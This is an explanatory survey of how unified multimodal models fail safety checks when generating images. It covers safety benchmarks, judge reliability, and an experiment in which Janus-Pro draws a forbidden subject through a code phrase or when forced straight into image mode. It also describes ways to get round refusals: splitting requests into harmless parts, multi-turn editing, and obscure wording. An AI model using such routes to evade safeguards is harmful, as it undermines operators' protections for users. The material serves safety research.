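# Safety vulnerabilities of image generation in unified multimodal models

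## How a unified model turns a request into an image, and where it can refuse

A unified multimodal model (a unified model, for short) is an AI system that takes in text and images and can produce both. Given a photograph of a dog, it can name the breed or draw the same dog on a beach. Earlier systems mostly did one job or the other. Vision-language models answered questions about pictures in words, and text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion turned captions into pictures. The half of a unified model that produces text answers is usually called the understanding side, and the half that produces images is called the generation side. However, *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts plain text writing as generation, so its "generation" results may be about text.

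Four models come up often in the safety studies. Anyone can download and run three of them: DeepSeek's Janus-Pro (released in January 2025), ByteDance's BAGEL (May 2025) and Show-o2 (June 2025). Google offers the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana, only as a service. Each of the three open models builds on an existing language model, called its backbone. Janus-Pro uses DeepSeek-LLM, while BAGEL and Show-o2 use Qwen2.5.

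The backbone matters because developers often put language models through safety alignment, training that makes a model decline harmful requests. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes two common methods: fine-tuning the model on better example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that fit people's safety preferences. For a language model, this training concerns only words, so it may not carry over when the same network generates images. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, wrote 6,802 test requests, ran them on 15 models, and found that in nearly all of the models, requests for images led to harmful output more often than requests for text.

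### Three designs

A language model handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by predicting the next token, appending it, and predicting again. One way to add pictures is to turn them into tokens too, and Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Janus-Pro*, do exactly that. Their tokenizer shrinks an image of 384 × 384 pixels to a grid of 24 × 24 cells and gives each cell a number from a codebook of 16,384 visual codes, so one picture becomes 576 numbers. To draw, the model predicts these numbers one after another:

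$$p(v_1,\dots,v_{576}\mid \text{prompt})=\prod_{i=1}^{576}p(v_i\mid v_1,\dots,v_{i-1},\text{prompt})$$

A decoder then turns the finished grid into pixels. The large network in the middle is the same one that writes text, but the last layer differs. Janus-Pro keeps the language model's prediction head and adds a separate, randomly initialized head for image codes.

A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over a series of steps until an image remains. Some unified models also produce text this way. Lee and colleagues list MMaDA, FUDOKI and UniDisc as models that refine text and image tokens together, in any order.

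Hybrids write text token by token and draw by diffusion or a close relative of it, and most of the open models in Lee and colleagues' tests belong here. *Show-o2* (2025) introduced one, with a language head for text and a "flow head" for images. BAGEL is another. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, train it with a method called rectified flow. In its standard form, training mixes a compressed picture $x$ with noise $\varepsilon$ along a straight line,

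$$z_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,\varepsilon,$$

and the model learns to predict the direction $\varepsilon-x$ from the mixture. At drawing time it begins with pure noise and follows that direction backwards; Lee and colleagues ran BAGEL with 50 such steps.

BAGEL also keeps two full sets of weights. One processes text and the content of images the model reads. The other, which began as a copy of the first, processes only the compressed image tokens used to generate pictures. The two sets exchange information through shared attention at every layer. A tendency to refuse that is stored in the first set therefore seems able to influence the picture only through that attention, and nothing in the design guarantees that it will.

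A looser kind of hybrid joins a language model to a separate diffusion module. The language model produces a small number of latent tokens, which are vectors that summarize what to draw, and the diffusion module generates the image from them. Deng and colleagues rejected this design because compressing a long context into a few tokens loses information. BLIP3-o, which Lee and colleagues tested, uses a version that keeps the language backbone frozen and trains only the diffusion module.

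Outsiders cannot confidently say which of these designs the big commercial systems use. Deng and colleagues describe the techniques behind GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 as undisclosed.

### From prompt to picture

One of Chen and colleagues' sample prompts is a request for an image of a golden retriever lying on a wooden porch among autumn leaves. The request is harmless, which makes it a convenient example to follow.

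Before the prompt reaches the model, the service operator can run it through an input filter, such as a list of banned words or a small classifier. If the filter blocks the prompt, the user gets an error message or nothing. Lee and colleagues call this a system-level refusal, meaning that a component outside the model blocks the request.

If the filter lets the dog prompt through, the model processes it. If the model can produce text next, it may output a text refusal instead of an image. This is called a model-level refusal, and ordinary safety alignment teaches it.

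The model then draws the image, making 576 predictions in Janus-Pro or removing noise over a few dozen rounds in BAGEL. It produces no text at this stage, but developers can still influence what it draws. They could train it to paint an empty porch whenever someone asks for a dog, or weaken its ability to depict dogs at all. Liu and colleagues sort defences into four levels (input, encoder, generator and output), and these measures act at the encoder, which turns the request into internal vectors, and at the generator. Their effect is hard to measure, because an empty porch may mean that the training worked or that the model draws badly.

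Finally, the decoder produces pixels, and the service can run a classifier on the finished image before showing it. If the classifier blocks the image, this is again a system-level refusal. The classifier inspects the image itself, so it does not depend on how the user phrased the request.

A tester outside the system usually cannot tell whether a filter blocked the prompt or the image, because both may show up as an error. System-level and model-level refusals are easier to tell apart, and that distinction matters more to anyone judging a model rather than a service. Filters are part of the deployment, so a person who downloads Janus-Pro gets the weights but must add any input or output filters, and can also remove them.

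### When there is no step for saying no

A program can skip the written refusal by sending the model straight into image generation. In Lee and colleagues' runs, Janus-Pro produced a fixed sequence of 576 image tokens for every picture. In this mode, the image head chooses each token from 16,384 visual codes, none of which are words, so the model cannot write a refusal. A hybrid model that goes directly to removing noise also outputs a picture, whatever the request was.

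Peng and colleagues use this to explain what they saw in open models, where they say the separate generation pipeline makes it "structurally difficult" to refuse. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to compare the same model with and without a chance to write text first.

The calling program partly determines whether a model enters image mode. BAGEL can also write text before it draws. Deng and colleagues give an example in which the model, asked for a car made of small cars, first works out what the picture should contain and then writes itself a more detailed prompt. They present this step as a way to reason about the picture, without discussing safety. But the model could also refuse at this stage, and a filter could read the text before the image is drawn.

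The other reason is that a model with no step at which it can refuse may behave the same as one that was never trained to refuse. Chen and colleagues describe three training stages for Janus-Pro: training the connecting layers and the image head, joint pretraining, and fine-tuning on a mix of image understanding, plain text and image generation in the ratio 5:1:4. None of these is a safety stage. So if Janus-Pro generates whatever a user asks for, the cause may be the lack of a refusal step, the lack of refusal training, or both. Chameleon, an earlier open model from Meta that also generates tokens in sequence, would make a good comparison because its fine-tuning did include safety data. But Peng and colleagues tested only its text answers, because its image generation was unavailable to them.

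Unlike a unified model, some chat products send picture requests to a separate image model. A language model reads the conversation and writes a prompt for the image model, so there is always a text step, and the language model can refuse before the image model receives anything. The image model may see only that prompt and none of the conversation. If such a product refuses to draw something, the refusal is evidence about the language model, but little evidence of what the image model would do with the same request.

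Published results listed under one model name can come from two models. The "Gemini-2.5" row in Lee and colleagues' results combines Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures with Gemini 2.5 Pro for text, so comparing its text and image scores means comparing two products. They also tested Qwen-Image for pictures and Qwen2.5-VL for text, but listed those separately. They reached GPT-5 through a single interface, which doesn't show whether one model handled both text and images. Peng and colleagues gave both text and image tasks to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which makes their comparison cleaner.

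### What counts as a successful attack

A jailbreak is a request phrased or arranged so that a model does what its safety alignment should prevent. Liu and colleagues write the attacker's aim as an optimization problem:

$$\max_{\mathcal{X}_{adv}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}_{adv}}\big[S_{harm}(\mathcal{M}(x))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad S_{tox}(x)<\epsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{X}_{adv}$ is the attacker's set of inputs, $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, $S_{harm}$ scores how harmful that output is, and $S_{tox}$ scores how bad the input looks. The attacker wants the most harmful output from an input that looks mild enough to pass. By this definition, a model that draws a plainly harmful request has not been jailbroken, because the attacker had nothing to get around. Many results for open unified models come from plainly harmful requests, even when the score has "attack"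 in its name.

That score is the attack success rate, the share of test requests that end in an output judged harmful. The judge is usually another AI model. With $N$ requests and $h_i=1$ when request $i$ ends in harmful output,

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i .$$

Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests. It blocks 30, draws 20 so poorly that the pictures are harmless, and draws the other 50 as asked. Its attack success rate is 50%, but it would be 71% if only the 70 pictures it drew were counted, so the denominator matters. A model that never refuses but draws half of its pictures too poorly to be harmful also scores 50%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their risk scores alone cannot separate sound alignment from failure to follow instructions. A low rate is therefore reassuring only alongside some evidence that the model could have drawn the requested images.

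### Three meanings of "only in generation"

The claim that a danger appears only when a unified model generates images can mean any of three things. The distinction matters because each needs its own test and safeguard. A made-up example, in which an operator forbids images of dogs on sofas, helps show the difference without harmful content.

In the simplest case, a model refuses a request in text but draws the same content. For example, it might decline to describe a dog on a sofa but paint one when asked. To show this, a tester has to request the same content from the same model as both text and an image. If the model refuses only the text request, this suggests that the refusal did not carry over to images, or that the image route gave the model no point at which to refuse.

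Harm can also come from combining images or turns that are each harmless. In image composition, the user supplies two images and an instruction, and the model makes one new image from them. Suppose a model must not show a dog on a sofa. A photograph of a dog, a photograph of a sofa and the instruction "Put the animal on the furniture" are each allowed, but the resulting image breaks the rule. Multi-turn editing spreads the combination over several requests. Lee and colleagues use four turns, in which the model draws a picture from text and then edits it three times, each time starting from the previous picture. A model could refuse every direct request for a dog on a sofa and still fail these tests. A filter that checks each input separately would find nothing wrong, but a filter on the finished image could catch it. Text models have a similar weakness, since a user can also divide a harmful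 text request into harmless parts.

In the remaining case, the harmful output is text, and a generated image helps elicit it. The model generates an image that breaks no rule, the image stays in the conversation, and the model later writes something it would otherwise have withheld. BAGEL's design shows how an image could have this effect. Once the model has finished an image, it keeps a clean version in memory, and the text that follows can attend to it. None of Lee and colleagues' seven task types covers this case. In their image-to-text tests, the testers supply the image. A filter on finished images would not catch the violation, because the image is harmless and the violation is in the later text.

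## Building the tests and scoring the images

Two benchmarks from the spring of 2026 test unified models on text and images together. Lee and colleagues released UniSAFE in March, with 6,802 requests, and Peng and colleagues released Uni-SafeBench in April, with 2,939. Each covers seven tasks and reports the share of each model's outputs that are harmful. Their scores are not directly comparable, because the two groups wrote different kinds of requests and gave their judges different questions. For some sets of images, the choice of judge affects the result far more than the choice of model.

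### UniSAFE: several routes to one target

Lee and colleagues began by listing the kinds of content a model should not produce. The image list has 15 kinds in seven categories: violence, sexual content, hate, illicit and dangerous content, forgery, legal rights and disturbing content. The text list has 21 kinds in nine categories, adding cybersecurity, privacy and scams and leaving out legal rights.

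Each kind of content has 20 "triggers", the smallest elements that make a request break the rule. Some triggers came from people who read company policies and incident reports, others came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and human experts made the final choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro then placed each trigger in an ordinary setting. For images, the result is a target description of the picture that a safe model should decline to make.

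Take again the operator who forbids images of dogs on sofas. The trigger is "dog on a sofa", and one target might be a dog asleep on a sofa in a sunny living room. Lee and colleagues' method would turn this target into four requests:

- **Text-to-image:** the user describes the whole scene in words.
- **Image editing:** the user supplies a photograph of a living room with a cushion on the sofa and asks the model to swap the cushion for a dog.
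- **Image composition:** as before, the user supplies the dog and the sofa in separate photographs.
- **Multi-turn editing:** the model draws an empty living room, and the later edits bring in the sofa and the dog.

All four requests are for the same picture, so if a model refuses the text-to-image request but carries out the composition, the topic can't explain the difference. However, the requests differ in concealment as well as in the number of images. The text-to-image request names the forbidden thing openly, while the other three spread it across parts that each look harmless. A high failure rate on composition may therefore come from the concealment and have little to do with the images.

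The text tasks start from a separate set of targets. Here a target is an instruction, such as a request for tips on training a dog to sleep on the sofa. The user can type the instruction, show it to the model as a picture of text, or split it between a picture and a question. These three versions share a target with one another, but no text target is paired with an image target. The total is

$$781\times 4+1{,}226\times 3=6{,}802,$$

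with 781 targets for images and 1,226 for text. (An appendix table lists 862 image targets, which would make 7,126 requests. It may predate the last round of checking.)

UniSAFE is much better suited to comparing image tasks with each other, or text tasks with each other, than to comparing images with text. The two groups differ in their topics and in how they phrase requests. The text instructions give an innocent-sounding purpose, whereas the text-to-image requests describe the forbidden scene directly. An innocent purpose should make refusals rarer, which would make models look less safe on text. The topics that appear in only one group could bias the comparison in either direction.

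Two Gemini models were also tested on the benchmark they helped build. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the requests, was tested on the text ones, and served as a judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made the input photographs and was tested on the image tasks. When it refused to make an input photograph, Lee and colleagues discarded the request, so every remaining photograph had already passed Gemini's safeguards. This may make Gemini look weaker than models that had no part in the selection.

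Two experts then checked each target and its requests, and a third settled disagreements. They dropped a target if any of its versions could not plausibly lead to the intended output. This keeps the comparison between tasks fair. Otherwise, a model could score well on composition just because the composition requests made no sense.

### Uni-SafeBench: requests from many sources

Peng and colleagues took many of their requests from existing datasets. Their text-to-image requests come from T2ISafety, a benchmark for ordinary image generators, and their text requests extend AdvBench, a 2023 collection of harmful instructions. Four other datasets supplied or inspired the questions about pictures. Three language models voted on the category of each borrowed request, and human reviewers resolved the doubtful ones.

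They found no suitable dataset for harmful image editing, so they built one. Language models drafted the instructions, and people rewrote them to sound like real users, who tend to write less formally.

Only two of the seven tasks in Uni-SafeBench produce images. Their 390 text-to-image requests and 229 edits make up 21% of the benchmark, compared with 46% for the image tasks in UniSAFE. A model's overall score on Uni-SafeBench therefore mostly reflects its text answers, so readers interested in images need the separate scores for the two image tasks. The benchmark has no image composition or multi-turn editing.

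The category samples are also small, with 30 text-to-image requests for each of 13 kinds of content. If a model fails on half of the 30 requests in a category, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points either way. For all 229 edits, the margin at the same failure rate is between 6 and 7 points. The category scores are useful for spotting a possible weakness but too imprecise for ranking models.

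Each task has its own source, so a gap between two tasks may only mean that one dataset is harder than the other. Mixing sources also makes the quirks of a single language model less likely to affect the whole test. However, AdvBench has been public for three years, and developers may have trained their models to refuse some of its requests.

### What the judges score

Lee and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judges. A refusal automatically gets a risk rating of 0. For any other output, each judge decides whether it is harmful and rates it 1 (no harm), 2 (moderate risk) or 3 (high risk). The attack success rate is the average of the yes-or-no decisions, and the average risk rating is the mean of the 0-to-3 ratings.

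The success rate averages the three judges' verdicts rather than taking a majority vote, so a picture that only one judge flags as harmful counts as a third of a success. A rate of 33% could mean that all three judges flagged the same third of the pictures, or that one judge flagged every picture and the other two flagged none.

Lee and colleagues calculate the published rate by averaging within each kind of content, then within each category, and finally across categories, rather than taking the plain share of requests. This keeps a category with many requests from dominating. Violence contains three kinds of image content and every other category contains two, so one failure on graphic violence counts about two-thirds as much as one failure on forged documents.

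The risk rating treats refusing as better than producing something harmless, so a model that produces harmful output more often can still get a better (lower) average rating. When the harmful instruction was given as an image of text, Show-o (the predecessor of Show-o2) had an attack success rate of 0.0%, possibly because it could not read the instruction, and an average risk rating of 1.00. GPT-5 had a higher success rate, 5.5%, but a lower risk rating, 0.42, because it refused so often. The success rate is the better measure of how much harmful output a model produced, because the average risk rating also depends on how often the model refused.

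Peng and colleagues use one judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, to run two checks on each output. The first, which they call intrinsic safety, uses only the output. The second, contextual safety, also uses a short summary of what the user wanted, which a language model extracts from the request. An output counts as safe overall only if it passes both checks.

The request can matter when judging whether an image is harmful. Suppose a made-up rule forbids faking evidence about pets, and a user uploads a photograph of a dog beside a sofa and asks for a small tear in the fabric so that the dog will get the blame. The edited picture looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the request. This is often true of edits, because the change can be slight. Peng and colleagues' judge rated 50.2% of BAGEL's edits harmful when given the intent and 27.1% when given only the picture.

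The extra information may lead the judge to see the expected harm in an ambiguous picture, because the model that writes the summary also receives the request's harm category.

### Checking the judges against people

To validate their judges, Lee and colleagues asked three people to rate a sample of up to 3,540 outputs from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen models. The judges' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.962, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But this correlation is across 20 averages, one for each combination of model and task, and each average covers 150 or more outputs. It can therefore be high even if the judges misrate individual images, because those errors can cancel out in the averages.

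The correlation would also stay at 0.962 if the judges rated everything half a point too low, because correlation ignores constant differences. Lee and colleagues report the underlying averages, in which the judges were more lenient than people, mainly on text. The table gives the mean rating for each model, weighting all tasks equally.

| Model under test | Images: people | Images: judges | Text: people | Text: judges |
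|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Qwen-Image and Qwen2.5-VL | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 1.67 |

The judges' ratings were close to people's on images but about 0.3 points lower on text. This matters for the claim that unified models are less safe when they generate images. For Gemini 2.5, the gap between images and text is 0.31 points according to the judges and 0.09 according to people. For GPT-5, it is 0.55 according to the judges and still a clear 0.34 according to people. For the Qwen models, people saw no gap. Human raters saw only a sample, and the risk rating has the problems described above, so these figures are not conclusive, but they suggest that the full benchmark exaggerates the difference between images and text.

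The sample is also limited to outputs from three strong model families. It includes none from the weaker open models, whose pictures are often harder to interpret, so the correlation doesn't show whether the judges score those pictures reliably.

Peng and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on each output, which is a more demanding test. On text-to-image pictures, the judge agreed with the labels 92.31% of the time when it knew the intent and 92.82% when it did not. On the 229 edited pictures, it agreed 93.01% of the time when it knew the intent (16 disagreements) and 79.91% when it did not (46 disagreements).

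Raw agreement can flatter a judge when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share that chance would produce. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For edits, the judge's kappa against people was 0.86 with the intent and 0.58 without it. But the people agreed among themselves only at 0.63 when they judged edits without the request. A better judge model would probably not help much here, because the edited picture often doesn't contain enough information to decide.

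### The same pictures under different judges

*Unsafe by Reciprocity* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the clearest example of how much the judge matters. As a baseline for their study of attacks, Wang and Huang gave BAGEL the unmodified sexual-content prompts from I2P, an older collection of prompts for image generators, then scored the same images with three judges.

NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, flagged 12.78% of the pictures as unsafe. Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images in general, flagged 18.47%, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, flagged 66.70%.

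The figures probably differ mainly because these judges check for different things. NudeNet flags a picture only if it detects one of five kinds of exposure with a probability above 0.5. The vision-language model decides whether the picture matches a harm label, and since I2P has no such labels, Wang and Huang had GPT-4o write one for each prompt. A suggestive picture of clothed people could match a broad label but contain nothing that NudeNet looks for. The vision-language model may also answer yes too often, but checking this would require human labels for these pictures. All three figures appear under the name "attack success rate", so quoting only one could make BAGEL look fairly safe or very unsafe.

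Judge models given the same instructions also produce different results. On UniSAFE's text-to-image requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 55.4% of BAGEL's outputs harmful, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 65.2% and GPT-5 nano 79.8%. Their ratings differed more for SEED-X, an older open model, on multi-turn editing, at 2.2%, 27.6% and 39.0% respectively. Lee and colleagues conclude that any one judge could replace all three. That seems fair for a rough ranking of strong models, but not for SEED-X's edited pictures.

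Peng and colleagues re-scored part of Uni-SafeBench with Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger version of their judge. When this judge could see the intent, the average unsafe rate for edits by BAGEL, Gemini and Tar-7B (another open unified model) rose from 36.0% to 42.3%. The rate for text answers barely changed, from 21.7% to 22.2%.

The text-to-image results changed the most between the two judges. The smaller judge's rates for four models ranged only from 19.1% for Gemini to 20.7% for BAGEL. The larger judge's rates were roughly twice as high for all four. BAGEL now had the lowest rate, at 39.9%, and Tar-7B the highest, at 45.5%. When the judges saw the pictures without the intent, their rates for each model differed by at most about 3.5 points. They seem to disagree mostly about whether a picture fulfils a harmful request, and much less about whether it looks harmful.

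Peng and colleagues write that their original results are unlikely to overestimate safety. If the larger judge is right, the results do overestimate it, and by a lot for text-to-image pictures. But the larger judge may well be wrong, despite its size. On text-to-image pictures, the smaller judge agreed with people about 92% of the time, and the larger judge agreed with the smaller one at most 75% of the time. If both figures held for the same set of pictures, the larger judge could agree with people at most about 83% of the time, less often than the smaller judge did.

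The re-scoring also left out some outputs that the larger judge's provider blocked. These were presumably among the more harmful ones, so even the comparison between the two judges somewhat underrepresents harmful outputs.

A difference of a few points between two models' safety scores means little, even when the same judge scored both. A difference between scores from two publications that used different judges means even less. A difference is more convincing when several judges with the same instructions rank the models in the same order, and when people have checked a sample that includes the weaker models.

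### Failed drawings and needless refusals

Both benchmarks count an image as safe if the model fails to draw the forbidden content, for example if it produces a brown smear instead of a forbidden dog. Lee and colleagues tell their judges to decide by what the image shows, even if the request was plainly harmful. Peng and colleagues' judge marks an image as safe if it lacks the requested harm and adds no other harm.

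Counting unrecognisable images as failed attacks makes sense for measuring harm that reaches a user, because nobody can misuse such an image. But if a later version of the same model drew the requested images properly, its attack success rate would rise even if it complied with harmful requests no more often than before. Lee and colleagues suspect that poor image generation explains why some open models score better than commercial ones on the harder image tasks. Peng and colleagues raise a similar doubt about BAGEL, which did well on requests that threaten privacy but may simply be bad at drawing recognisable people.

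Lee and colleagues try to separate alignment from incompetence with a "self-awareness score". The model under test says whether its own output is unsafe, and the score is the share of outputs on which it agrees with the outside judge:

$$\text{SAS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}[R_j=S_j].$$

Here $R_j$ is the judge's verdict on output $j$, $S_j$ is the model's own verdict, and the bracket equals 1 when they match. This measures how well a model recognises harm in its own output, but not whether it could have drawn the dog. A model that produces a smear and labels it safe gets full marks, because the judge also labels it safe.

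The benchmarks also don't detect when a service refuses too much. Every request in UniSAFE and Uni-SafeBench is meant to lead to something harmful, so a service that refused all of them would get a perfect score, even if it also refused harmless requests such as drawing a cat on a sofa.

Lee and colleagues consider over-refusal when they define harm. For each category, they list acceptable content, such as neutral medical images under graphic violence. These lists can help a judge avoid marking an acceptable image as harmful, but they don't show whether a model would generate one. To find out, a tester has to send harmless requests and count the refusals. This gap matters most for GPT-5. Lee and colleagues found that most of its harmless results were refusals, but their data don't show how many harmless requests it would also have refused.

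Peng and colleagues say that harmless but sensitive requests are outside their scope. They do run general tests of ability, including T2I-CompBench for drawing and KRIS-Bench for editing, to catch models that refuse everything. These tests work for extreme cases such as Chameleon, which had an overall safety rate of 99.31% on text answers but the lowest score for answering ordinary questions about pictures. They could miss a model that refuses only harmless requests resembling forbidden ones, since a general drawing test may contain few such requests.

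Testers could help correct both faults by writing a harmless version of each harmful request, which keeps the scene but drops the forbidden element. For example, it could ask for the same living room with the dog on the rug. If the model refuses the harmless version, it is refusing too much. If it accepts but produces a smeared image, then a smeared image in response to the original request is poor evidence of safety. UniSAFE already has most of the material for this, because Lee and colleagues built each image target by adding a trigger to an acceptable scene.

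## Checking whether a learned refusal carries over to images

A benchmark score can't show why a model generated an image it should have refused, because outsiders rarely know which requests the developer trained it to refuse. Experimenters can get around this by training a model to refuse something and then looking for where the refusal fails. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) did this with Janus-Pro in *Modal Aphasia*, treating a harmless subject, pictures of feet, as forbidden.

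### Drawing without describing

The experiment grew out of a finding about memory. Aerni and colleagues use "modal aphasia" to mean that a model can draw something accurately from memory but can't describe it in words. (In medicine, aphasia is the loss of the ability to produce or understand language.)

The first example is ChatGPT running GPT-5. It drew nine famous film posters and, in separate conversations, described the same posters without seeing them. Each drawing and description was marked against a checklist for that poster. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements and the descriptions failed 45%. For the second Harry Potter film, the description included Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy, none of whom appear on the poster or in ChatGPT's drawing of it.

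ChatGPT might pass drawing requests to a separate image model, in which case the two models may simply have learned different things. Tests on Janus-Pro and Harmon, a small open unified model, provide more convincing evidence. Aerni and colleagues trained both to draw 600 invented people from their names, changing only the backbone's weights, so anything the models learned about the faces had to be stored in the same network that writes text. When the models answered multiple-choice questions about each person's eyes, hair and accessories, they did little better than guessing, which gives about 20%. Their drawings were roughly three times as accurate as their answers.

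In a second test, made-up words stood for shapes, colours, patterns and positions. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but when it had to choose which position a word stood for, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

The models had been trained to turn a name into a picture, but never into a description. Aerni and colleagues compare this to a known weakness of language models, which can learn that A is B and still fail to answer that B is A. This could be a safety problem because a refusal learned through words may not cover something the model learned only through pictures.

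### Teaching Janus-Pro to refuse

The experiment had two training stages. In the first, Aerni and colleagues collected 50 photographs of feet and trained Janus-Pro to draw feet when given the phrase "secondary balance units". The phrase, which had fewer than ten Google search results, stands in for a code word from an online forum that ends up in the training data without the developer noticing. For each photograph they also included 32 ordinary pictures, so that the model would not draw feet for every prompt.

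The second stage, safety training, used 110 requests for pictures of feet, some deliberately misspelled, each paired with the same written refusal. It also used 110 requests for ordinary pictures, for which the model learned to write a short acceptance followed by the marker that starts an image. Both stages changed only the backbone. Aerni and colleagues trained three models with this procedure, each with a different random seed.

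In the main test, the models could write text before generating an image, so they had a chance to refuse. Each model received two plainly worded requests for feet and two that used the code phrase, with each request repeated 512 times. Each model also received the prompts from GenEval, a standard image generation benchmark, as a check that it had not learned to refuse everything.

| Request | Average refusal rate, three models |
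|---|---|
| Ordinary objects | 0% |
| Feet, in plain words | 89% |
| Feet, by the code phrase | 24% |

The 24% average combines two models that never refused the code phrase with a third that must have refused it about 72% of the time. A developer following this recipe could have ended up with either kind of model by chance, and couldn't have found out which without knowing the phrase.

Aerni and colleagues then prevented the models from replying in text by starting every reply with the marker that opens an image, which is how Janus-Pro normally runs when it draws. The models could still draw feet, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which counted only pictures that clearly showed them. This is expected, since the second stage trained the models on written replies and the decision to start an image, but not on the image codes. The models' GenEval score was also almost the same as the original Janus-Pro's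 (0.73 versus 0.74).

This is close to the comparison missing from Peng and colleagues' explanation of why open models don't refuse image requests. The same trained models refused 89% of plain requests when they could write first, but could draw feet when they had to start with an image. Refusal training therefore helps Janus-Pro only if the program running it allows a written answer. Aerni and colleagues could not run the experiment on Harmon because its image generation method always produces an image.

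### What the code phrase tests

Aerni and colleagues attribute the result to modal aphasia. On their account, the trained models connect the phrase with feet when generating images but not when generating text, so the phrase doesn't trigger the refusal. The results with faces and shapes make this plausible, but Aerni and colleagues don't report asking these three models what the phrase means.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned to refuse only requests that use familiar words for feet. Text-only language models can also comply with unusual rewordings of requests they would normally refuse. To test which explanation is right, one could teach another copy of Janus-Pro the phrase through text alone, using sentences stating that secondary balance units are feet, and then give it the same refusal training. If that copy refused the phrase and the picture-trained copies did not, the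 likely cause would be the gap between pictures and words. If both complied, the cause would be the unfamiliar wording.

The model that refused 72% of the time is also hard to interpret. It may have connected the phrase with feet, which the words "balance units" hint at. Or it may have learned to refuse odd wording, because the misspelled requests were all forbidden and the allowed requests were ordinary captions. A few harmless requests with equally strange names would have helped settle this.

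For a developer, the practical problem is the same under either explanation, since nobody can list every name for a forbidden thing.

A more important limit is that the second stage taught the models to refuse requests for *pictures* of feet. The experiment therefore doesn't test the simplest version of the worry, that a model trained not to describe something might still draw it. Testing that would require training a model to decline written questions about feet and then asking it for a picture.

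The evidence is also narrow because it comes from one model with 7 billion parameters, one subject, one phrase and 110 examples of refusing. Each of the three versions tested received 1,024 code-phrase requests, so its refusal rate is well measured, but the rates varied too much to predict the rate for a fourth. Commercial developers can train on far more refusals and can also filter the finished image. The experiment shows that a model can refuse most plain requests for a subject but still draw it in response to another phrase. It does not show how common such gaps are in systems like GPT-5 or Gemini.

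### How often models refuse image requests

Peng and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it explicitly states a refusal and nothing harmful follows. By this measure, seven open models (Janus-Pro, JanusFlow, Emu3, Harmon, Show-o2, BAGEL and Tar-1.5B) refused none of the 390 unsafe text-to-image requests in Uni-SafeBench. The published rate for each is 0.000, and a single refusal would have rounded to 0.003. BAGEL also refused none of the 229 harmful image-editing requests.

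The same models did refuse some harmful text requests, and their rates varied widely. Show-o2 refused 51.9%, Janus-Pro 39.8%, Emu3 2.1% and JanusFlow 1.4%. (Unification can also weaken refusals in text answers, which is a separate effect.)

If refusing an image request depended only on what a model had learned, Show-o2 would probably have refused at least a few. The row of exact zeros more likely comes from running every model in a mode where it can't write text. Peng and colleagues' phrase "structurally difficult" fits Harmon well but is too strong for Janus-Pro. Aerni and colleagues got Janus-Pro to refuse most plain requests after a small amount of training, once it was allowed to write first, so its zero applies only to the way people normally run it.

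Peng and colleagues' judge rated 66.2% of Janus-Pro's text-to-image results as safe. None of these results were refusals, so the safe ratings all depended on what the model happened to draw.

Lee and colleagues report that the open models in UniSAFE didn't refuse any requests, including text requests. The difference from Uni-SafeBench may come from the wording, since UniSAFE gives its text requests an innocent-sounding purpose. Show-o probably did refuse a few, though. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, its answers to text requests had an average risk rating of 0.98, and the average can be below 1 only if some answers got a 0, the rating reserved for refusals.

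GPT-5 and Gemini did stop some image requests, but only through system-level refusal. For text requests, GPT-5 mostly refused in words (model-level refusal), while Gemini's refusals were also mostly system-level. Lee and colleagues suggest that the services run extra filters during image generation. That seems likely, although a service could also be discarding an internal model's written refusal and showing an error message instead.

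The published scores also put limits on how often each system refused. Let $r$ be the share of requests refused, $a$ the attack success rate and $h$ the share of outputs rated high risk. On UniSAFE's 0-to-3 scale, the average risk rating (ARR) is then

$$\text{ARR}=(1-r-a)+2(a-h)+3h=1-r+a+h.$$

Since $h$ lies between 0 and $a$, the refusal rate lies between $1+a-\text{ARR}$ and $1+2a-\text{ARR}$. A negative lower limit means the rate could be zero.

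| Task | GPT-5 refused | Gemini 2.5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | 48–75% | 12–56% |
| Image editing | 33–62% | 0–31% |
| Image composition | 8–43% | 0–25% |
| Multi-turn editing | 34–66% | 0–35% |
| Typed text request | 59–65% | 1–38% |

The ranges are wide, but they don't overlap for GPT-5's service, which refused at least 48% of the text-to-image requests and at most 43% of the compositions. Both sets of requests were meant to produce the same pictures, so its filters depend partly on how the request is made.

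Since an operator can change a filter without retraining the model, these rates say little about what the image generator would do without one.

### Do models recognise the harm they draw?

Lee and colleagues conclude that some models recognise a harmful request and still fail to block the output. This would be a different failure from modal aphasia, where the model lacks the verbal knowledge. Their evidence is the self-awareness score, which measures how often a model's verdict on its own output matches the outside judge's. Most of the stronger models scored around 60 out of 100. GPT-5 had the lowest risk rating but a low self-awareness score.

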